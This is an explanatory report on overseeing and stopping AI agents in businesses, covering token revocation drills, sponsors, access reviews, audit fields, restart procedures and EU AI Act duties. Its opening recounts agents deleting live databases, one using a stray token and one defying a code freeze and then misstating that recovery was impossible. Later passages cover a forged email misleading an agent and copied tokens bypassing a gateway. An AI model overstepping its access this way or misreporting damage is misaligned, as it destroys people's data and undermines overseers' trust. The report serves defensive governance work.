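An agent can also do all its damage in one call. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and it found a token for the hosting company, Railway, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. The deletion took one call and, by his account, nine seconds.

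Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed most of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, but gave no duration. The token was long-lived and had access to everything in the account. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

The two accounts differ on the available permissions and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, while Abdelwahab said narrower ones existed but the product didn't make the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups were gone and restored a three-month-old one. Railway later recovered all the data and said its interface had only made the backups look unavailable.

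A kill switch wouldn't have helped, because the harm was complete once Railway accepted the call. Disabling the agent's identity beforehand wouldn't have helped either, since the token didn't depend on one. A token that could manage only domains would have prevented the deletion, as would a rule at Railway requiring a person to approve every deletion before it ran. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, which gives customers far longer than 85 minutes to notice and reverse a mistake.

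Ev Kontsevoy argued in TechInformed that PocketOS shows the kill switch is the wrong answer, and that companies should stop agents from ever acting outside policy. He is the chief executive of Teleport, an identity company that sells products for this purpose. Kontsevoy is right about harm that takes a single call. But policies have gaps, and much of the harm an accounts-payable agent could do would be spread over dozens of payments, so shutting it off after the tenth would still prevent the rest.

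In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, didn't follow an order while Jason Lemkin was using it. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when it should have changed nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database.

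Okta puts the loss at 1,206 records within seconds. Its account is second-hand, and it uses the story to promote its own short-lived tokens. If the deletion was that fast, nobody could have stopped it partway through.

Masad's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones automatically. If the agent's credentials had worked only in development, it couldn't have reached the live data. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code, according to Fortune (2025).

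A company can also enforce a code freeze by removing the agent's permission to write to the live database, and it can do this in advance if the freeze is planned. If the freeze starts at noon and tokens last an hour, an administrator should remove the permission by 11 a.m. so that all tokens issued before the change have expired by noon.

### Measuring the delay in a drill

The only reliable way to find out how long an agent's access lasts is to shut one off and see. ERNW's method works well for this. It sent a request to each application every ten seconds, triggered an event and noted when the application began to refuse the token. The invented company could run the drill as follows:

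1. **Create a test agent.** It should come from the same blueprint as the accounts-payable agent and have the same kinds of access, but only to test suppliers and a test bank account.
2. **Collect fresh tokens.** The security team gets one for each application and each access pattern, and records when it expires. They copy the tokens to another machine, as a thief would.
3. **Start the requests.** A script on each machine sends a harmless request to every application every ten seconds. It should include writes as well as reads, such as saving a draft payment, because an application may treat them differently.
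4. **Give the order.** An administrator shuts off the agent exactly as she would in an emergency, and someone notes the time.
5. **Find the last accepted call.** The script should keep running after the first refusal. Michev found that Graph refused a token for one query but still accepted it for another.
6. **Ask for new tokens.** The script tries the agent's refresh tokens and credentials, which should all fail.
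7. **Repeat the drill.** Three or more runs give an idea of the range, since ERNW's times at Graph varied by minutes for the same event.

The company has to test every application because a revocation at the identity provider may not reach them all. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* lists the tokens and session cookies that Okta clears, but notes that each application manages the ones it issues itself.

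For the accounts-payable agent, a drill might produce these invented results:

| Application | Last accepted call after the order | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 4 minutes | CAE works for the agent's user account |
| Finance system | 58 minutes | It verifies tokens itself and receives no revocations |
| Payment service, through the gateway | 5 seconds | The gateway checks every call |
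| Payment service, directly | 59 minutes | It accepts calls that bypass the gateway |

The fourth row shows the most urgent problem. A company that tested only the gateway would conclude that payments stop in five seconds, but a thief with a copied token could keep using it for almost an hour.

Logs can confirm the results and may help explain them. Entra's sign-in logs record whether each token was a CAE token. One sign-in can produce several entries, only one of which has the CAE marker, so staff should check the non-interactive sign-ins too. While Agent ID was in preview, requests from an agent identity looked like those of any other application in Microsoft Graph's activity logs, so Microsoft recommended matching them with the sign-in logs to identify the agent.

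These steps measure only what happens after the order. To measure detection and decision as well, the company should occasionally stage a compromise without telling the analyst on duty, because an expected drill will probably make the decision look faster than it would be in a real incident at 2 a.m. The company can then time the alert and the analyst's decision, and add the delay already measured at each application.

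Using a test agent also avoids a long interruption to real work. Microsoft says that when an administrator re-enables a user account soon after disabling it, SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40. The company should still shut off the real agent occasionally, at a quiet time, because the real agent may have an old key or a forgotten connection that the test agent lacks.

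### What shorter token lives cost

If an application can't receive revocations, the company can give the agent tokens that expire sooner. With a five-minute token, the total delay in the worked case falls from 85 minutes to 30, and the number of calls falls from 10,200 to 3,600. That is close to the 3,000 calls that remain when a gateway checks every call. Five minutes is the shortest lifetime Okta allows for agents' access tokens.

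Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes in general and said this was a "blunt object" that hurt reliability and user experience without eliminating the risk. The effect on user experience matters less when an agent works under its own identity, because its software can renew a token without interrupting anyone.

Short-lived tokens still pose a reliability problem because they increase the load on the identity provider. If 1,000 agents each use three applications, the provider has to issue 3,000 tokens an hour when tokens last 60 minutes, and 36,000 when they last five. Load is a concern even at ordinary lifetimes, so Entra gives each token a random life of between 60 and 90 minutes to avoid hourly surges in demand, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*.

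Short token lifetimes also make an outage more damaging. If the identity provider fails for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens loses access before the service returns. With 60-minute tokens whose expiry times are evenly spread, only about a sixth would expire during the outage.

In Entra, shortening the token lifetime may have no effect, because the setting does not apply to programs that use continuous access evaluation (CAE). A company that shortens the lifetime should check the expiry time on the tokens its agents receive.

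The invented company doesn't need the same token lifetime for every system. It could use five-minute tokens for the payment service and the finance system, where an extra hour of access could be expensive. The agent could keep longer-lived tokens for the purchase-order archive, which it can only read, so an outage at the identity provider would interrupt less of its work.

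## Owners, records and the return to service

Approval rules and kill switches stop working if nobody maintains them. Each agent needs an accountable owner who can order a shutdown and decide when the agent may work again. The company also needs records that show why a control failed, or it may restart the agent with the same weakness.

### Naming an owner

An agent's owner is the named person who answers for what it does and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft Entra calls this person the sponsor and uses "owner" for a technical administrator, here called a technical owner, who manages the agent's settings and credentials. The accounts-payable agent's owner could be the accounts-payable manager, who knows what a normal payment looks like. The developer who built the agent would be a technical owner.

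Microsoft requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent identity, but its governance overview allows for agents without one, so a company should check whether its existing agents have sponsors. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that user the sponsor. A developer who set up a trial agent could therefore be accountable, without realising it, for an agent that now handles supplier payments.

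Entra also accepts some groups as sponsors, and every member then has a sponsor's rights. This provides cover when someone is on holiday, but if twelve people are accountable, each may expect another to act. The company should name one person as owner and one or two others as deputies.

When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this happens silently unless the company has set up workflows to announce it. An administrator can add tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs within the company. Microsoft describes the automatic transfer only for people who leave, so an accounts-payable manager who moves to sales might remain the agent's sponsor for years.

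After the transfer, the agent has a named owner, but that person may know nothing about it. A company could give new owners 14 days to confirm what each agent is for, and suspend any agent they don't confirm. According to EntraDiff, Microsoft is previewing policies of this kind, with periodic reconfirmation, a minimum number of sponsors and a grace period before enforcement.

Another preview policy covers inactive agents. It notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455, which leaves a year between disabling and deletion to notice a mistake. An agent that runs only once a year, to prepare the annual accounts, would need an exception. The policy also does nothing about an abandoned agent that still runs every night.

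### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

More people should have the authority to stop an agent than to restart it. A needless stop usually means a few hours of manual work, while a premature restart could give a thief a second chance.

Under Microsoft's current documentation, sponsors can disable agents but not enable them. Earlier documentation allowed both, and *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records the September correction. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake needs a technical owner or an administrator to restore it. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) records the same change to the staff guide, so a company with an older emergency plan should check whom the plan names to restart agents.

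A sponsor's power to stop an agent is also limited, because Microsoft doesn't let sponsors change an agent's user account. An administrator has to disable the account that gives the accounts-payable agent its mailbox.

An agent's technical owner can restart it, and that owner can be a piece of software. A deployment tool in that role could re-enable the agent during a routine update an hour after an analyst disabled it. The company should either make the tool check for an open incident first or remove it from the role.

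The invented company might divide the authority like this:

| Decision | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Hold the agent's payments | Any clerk or treasurer who is suspicious |
| Suspend the agent or shut it off | The owner, a deputy or the security analyst on duty |
| Restart it after a false alarm | The analyst, once the owner agrees |
| Restart it after a compromise | The owner and the head of security together |

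The owner alone shouldn't decide when to restart the agent after a compromise, because her pile of unpaid invoices gives her a strong motive to believe that the problem is over. The head of security has the opposite bias and might keep the agent off for weeks. If they disagree, the finance director can decide.

### Reviewing an agent's access

Agents tend to accumulate permissions because people grant access for a project and don't remove it when the project ends. In an access review, a person regularly checks an agent's permissions and decides which ones it should keep.

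In July, Okta (2026) announced access reviews for agents as an early-access feature. Reviewers see, side by side, the people and agents that can use a system. The product can revoke stale connections automatically, and it logs who made each decision and when. The announcement doesn't define "stale", so a company should find out the threshold before switching on automatic revocation.

Microsoft offers access packages, which are bundles of permissions that can have an end date. As the date approaches, the sponsor receives a notice and can request an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. An agent can also request a package for itself, so the company should require a person to approve such requests.

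Expiry by default suits permissions that the company can easily restore. It is riskier for the accounts-payable agent's access to the payment service, because that access could lapse while the owner is on holiday. Deputies should also receive the notices for access like this.

Periodic reviews of the agents themselves are less automated. At an online event in May 2026, Microsoft staff said that companies did these reviews manually and that more automation would follow. Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* treats a review policy and its enforcement as inseparable, and warns that blocking or deleting an agent that fails a review affects the people who depend on it.

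A list of permissions tells a reviewer little unless it also shows how the agent uses them. A quarterly review of the accounts-payable agent might look like this, with invented figures:

| Permission | Use in the past 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices in the mailbox | Daily | Keep |
| Release payments | 2,900 payments | Keep, with the existing limits |
| Change suppliers' bank details | 6 changes | Reduce to drafting changes for a clerk |
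| Read the payroll folder | Never | Revoke automatically |
| Export the supplier list for the annual audit | Never, but used last January | Revoke, and grant again for a week in January |
| Old payment key from the trial | 3 payments | Cancel today and investigate |

The company can safely automate the payroll decision because the agent has never used the permission and an administrator could restore it in minutes. A rule based only on recent use would keep the last entry, the most dangerous one. The directory has no record of that key, so the review can include it only if someone gets the list of keys from the payment service.

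### How rubber-stamping shows in the figures

Access reviews are as vulnerable to approval fatigue as single requests. Suppose a manager owns 40 agents with six permissions each. He makes all 240 decisions in 12 minutes on the last day of the review and renews 236 permissions.

Like a high approval rate, the 98% renewal rate proves little by itself. Three seconds per decision is more worrying. The clearest evidence comes from the permissions that looked unnecessary. If agents hadn't used 60 of the 240 permissions in the past 90 days, and the manager renewed 57 of those, he probably didn't look at the usage figures.

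The company can test whether reviewers notice unneeded access by giving a few agents access to an empty folder they have no use for. A reviewer who renews that access has missed an unneeded permission. Shortening the review list may solve the problem. If the company automatically revokes the 60 unused permissions, after a notice and with exceptions for annual tasks, the manager has 180 decisions left. If it also automatically renews low-risk permissions that agents use daily, he might have 20 left and could reasonably spend two minutes on each.

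### Seven audit fields and one bad payment

After something goes wrong, investigators depend on what the company's systems recorded at the time. The July 2026 draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires audit logs to be durable and tamper-evident, so nobody can alter a record without leaving a trace, and lists seven things that audit events must record.

Suppose the packaging supplier's €4,200 went to a fraudster. The clerk had asked the agent to pay whatever was due. Because the supplier's account had just changed, the payment service asked for approval, and a treasurer gave it. The records might contain the following, with invented values:

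| Required field | What the company's records contain |
|---|---|
| The agent's authenticated identifier | `ap-agent-01` |
| The user or system it acted for, if any | The clerk |
| The resource or tool | The payment service |
| The action requested and the decision | Pay €4,200 to the packaging supplier; allowed |
| The time and an identifier that links related records | Tuesday, 11:20; `pay-7731` |
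| Any security check or risk level that influenced the decision | Low risk |
| Any later restriction or revocation, and its cause | Thursday, 10:02: risk raised to high because the supplier denies changing its bank |

The investigator begins with `pay-7731`. The agent's identifier shows whose credentials the payment service accepted, but a thief with a copied token would leave the same entry. She therefore checks the log of the agent's own software and finds the identifier there, so the request came from the real agent.

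Next, she needs to know how the fraudster's account got into the supplier's record. The finance system's log shows that the agent requested the change on Monday at 16:40. That request has a different identifier, so she has to connect the two events through the supplier's number. She then traces the request to the forged email through the agent's software log.

Both requests were "allowed", but none of the seven required fields identifies who allowed them. The payment record names the clerk, so a hasty investigator might conclude that she approved the payment, when she only started the run. The required fields also don't include what the treasurer saw before approving.

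The company should therefore record more than the draft requires:

- who approved or refused the request, and how that person signed in;
- what the screen displayed, including the bank account;
- when the request appeared and when the person answered;
- which document or instruction led to the action; and
- which version of the approval rules applied.

With these records, the investigator can see that the treasurer answered in eight seconds, and that the screen showed a familiar name and amount but left out that the account was a day old. She can also see that the clerk approved Monday's change without recording a phone call to the supplier. To fix both problems, the company should have the payment screen show when the account last changed, and have the finance system refuse a change of bank details until someone has recorded the call.

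Okta calls its gateway's log a complete audit trail because it records the agent's identity, the user who started the task and the outcome. Those three items alone would not have explained this payment.

Detailed logs are themselves a risk because they contain suppliers' bank details, and a thief could use any live token stored in them. Kasselman and colleagues advise applications to log a token's identifier or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from it) instead of the token itself. The company should keep approval screens in a separate store that few people can read and the agent cannot change. The draft lets each company decide how long to keep logs. If payment fraud tends to come to light at the annual audit, six months would be too short.

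### Returning an agent to service

Restarting an agent takes more care than re-enabling its record. For the accounts-payable agent, the owner and the security team could work through these steps:

1. **Find the cause.** They establish what the agent did, what led to it and which control should have stopped it. If they can't find the cause, they treat the agent's credentials and stored data as compromised, and bring it back only with permissions that could do little harm.
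2. **Remove what misled it.** The forged email may still be in the mailbox, and the agent may have saved its contents in memory. They quarantine the email, clear or restore the memory and cancel leftover tasks. Otherwise, the agent could repeat the fraud on its first morning back.
3. **Replace the credentials.** They do this before re-enabling the agent. In Entra, they have to plan the change for every agent built from the same blueprint.
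4. **Reduce its permissions.** The agent can draft changes to bank details but no longer make them. It also loses anything that the last access review should have removed.
5. **Test it.** In a test environment, they send the agent the original email and variations on it. They also give it a few dozen ordinary invoices, since an agent that refuses everything would pass the security test.
6. **Settle the backlog.** The clerk marks every invoice that she paid by hand during the stoppage. If the agent faced 200 waiting invoices at once, it could pay some twice, and the surge might set off the alarms again.
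7. **Restore it in stages.** The agent regains its abilities one at a time, and someone checks the results before each step.

Testing can't prove that the agent is safe. If it resists all 20 variations of the forged email, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A real attacker will also try attacks outside those 20. The reduced permissions therefore matter more than the test result.

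The last step might take two weeks:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–2 | Read invoices and draft payments | A clerk finds no unexplained errors in the drafts |
| Days 3–5 | Pay up to £500, with a person approving each payment | Every payment matches its invoice and account |
| Days 6–10 | Pay up to £5,000 under automated review | No unexplained alarms, and a daily sample is correct |
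| From day 11 | Pay up to its old limit of £15,000 under automated review | The owner and the head of security sign off |

A false alarm needs a much shorter procedure. If the analyst finds that a spike in sign-ins came from the month-end run, she should be able to restore the agent within minutes, without new keys or a two-week trial. If every stop led to the full procedure, staff would learn not to stop agents.

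### Letting the record change the rules

The company based its approval rules on guesses about how often harm occurs and how well people catch it. After a few months, it can replace some of those guesses with its own figures.

Even a long run of approvals without a fraud can be too little evidence to justify dropping the review. If a company has handled 400 changes of bank details and none was fraudulent, the true fraud rate could still be about 1 in 130. At that rate, with £50,000 at stake, the expected loss would be £375 per change, and a £1 review that catches only 13.6% of frauds would save about £51. The company would need about 20,000 changes without a fraud before it could drop the review on this evidence. For £5,000 payments to a familiar supplier, about 2,000 would be enough, and the agent might make that many in two months. The company should count only payments old enough for a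 supplier to have complained.

Refusals can show where a fixed rule would work better than human review. If clerks refuse 30 payments in a quarter and 25 of those payments lacked a purchase order, the payment service could automatically reject any payment without one. If managers later reverse most of the refusals, the clerks may be working from unclear instructions.

The company should correct the specific cause of each false alarm. If sign-ins double at the end of every month, it can set the detector to allow for the increase on those days. Raising the threshold for the whole year would also hide unusual activity on a night in the middle of the month.

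Near misses matter because the next one may succeed. Suppose that among another 400 changes of bank details, one fraud succeeded and clerks stopped three. The cost calculation needs the rate of fraud before anyone reviews the requests, so it should count all four, which gives 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 400. The company should also ask how each stopped fraud came so close to succeeding. If a clerk stopped one only because she happened to know the supplier's owner, the rules failed to catch it.

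Changing the rules is also a sensitive action. Kasselman and colleagues want policies to be versioned and reviewable. One person could propose a change, and another could approve it after running the new rule against last quarter's records to see which payments it would have treated differently.

### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has binding rules on human oversight and on stopping an AI system. Article 14 covers how a provider designs a high-risk system, and Article 26 covers how a deployer, the organisation using it, runs it. A company that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer, judging by the definition of a provider quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

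Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. A control that only blocks new tokens might not meet this requirement, because it can leave the program running and a transaction half finished.

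The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the approval screen, but the deployer decides how many requests a clerk has to review in a day.

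Article 26 puts several duties on deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates;
- suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act;
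- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider;
- keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise; and
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, if those workers will be subject to it.

The law requires a deployer of a high-risk system to have people who can oversee it and a way to stop using it. It doesn't set a catch rate or a maximum shutdown time.

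Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company that regularly rebuilds its agents may lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

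The accounts-payable agent is probably not high-risk. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't among them. Adding a human approver wouldn't change the classification. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect a system's purpose and so can't remove its high-risk status.

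The agent's status could change if its purpose did. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A company that buys a general office agent should therefore read how the vendor describes it. A company that gives an existing agent a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties. This might happen if the invented company let the agent use approval records to rate its clerks' performance. The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

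Even for ordinary agents, the Act already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate or use AI systems for them. The July amendment softened this duty, which had been to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. If the Act covers the invented company, training its approvers to recognise a suspicious payment would be a sensible way to help meet the duty. Other laws, such as those on data protection and accounting, apply whether or not an agent is high-risk.

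### Advice from governments and standards bodies

The other guidance is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it compulsory. This includes the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which uses "MUST" for what a company has to do if it chooses to follow the draft. The advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its allies is also voluntary for private companies.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could use existing identity standards for agents. It asked for comments on matters such as how to link an agent's identity to the person who authorises its actions, and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The paper is useful as a list of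 unsolved problems, but it is not yet a standard that companies can comply with.

In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks companies to allocate responsibility for an agent among the people who build, run and use it, to decide which actions need human approval, and to check regularly that the approval process still works. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain accountable for what their agents do.

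The voluntary guidance covers more of the accounts-payable agent's daily work than the AI Act does, and the company can make parts of that guidance binding on itself and its suppliers. For example, its contract with the payment service could require the service to record who approved each payment, keep those records for two years and stop accepting requests from an agent within a minute of its deactivation.
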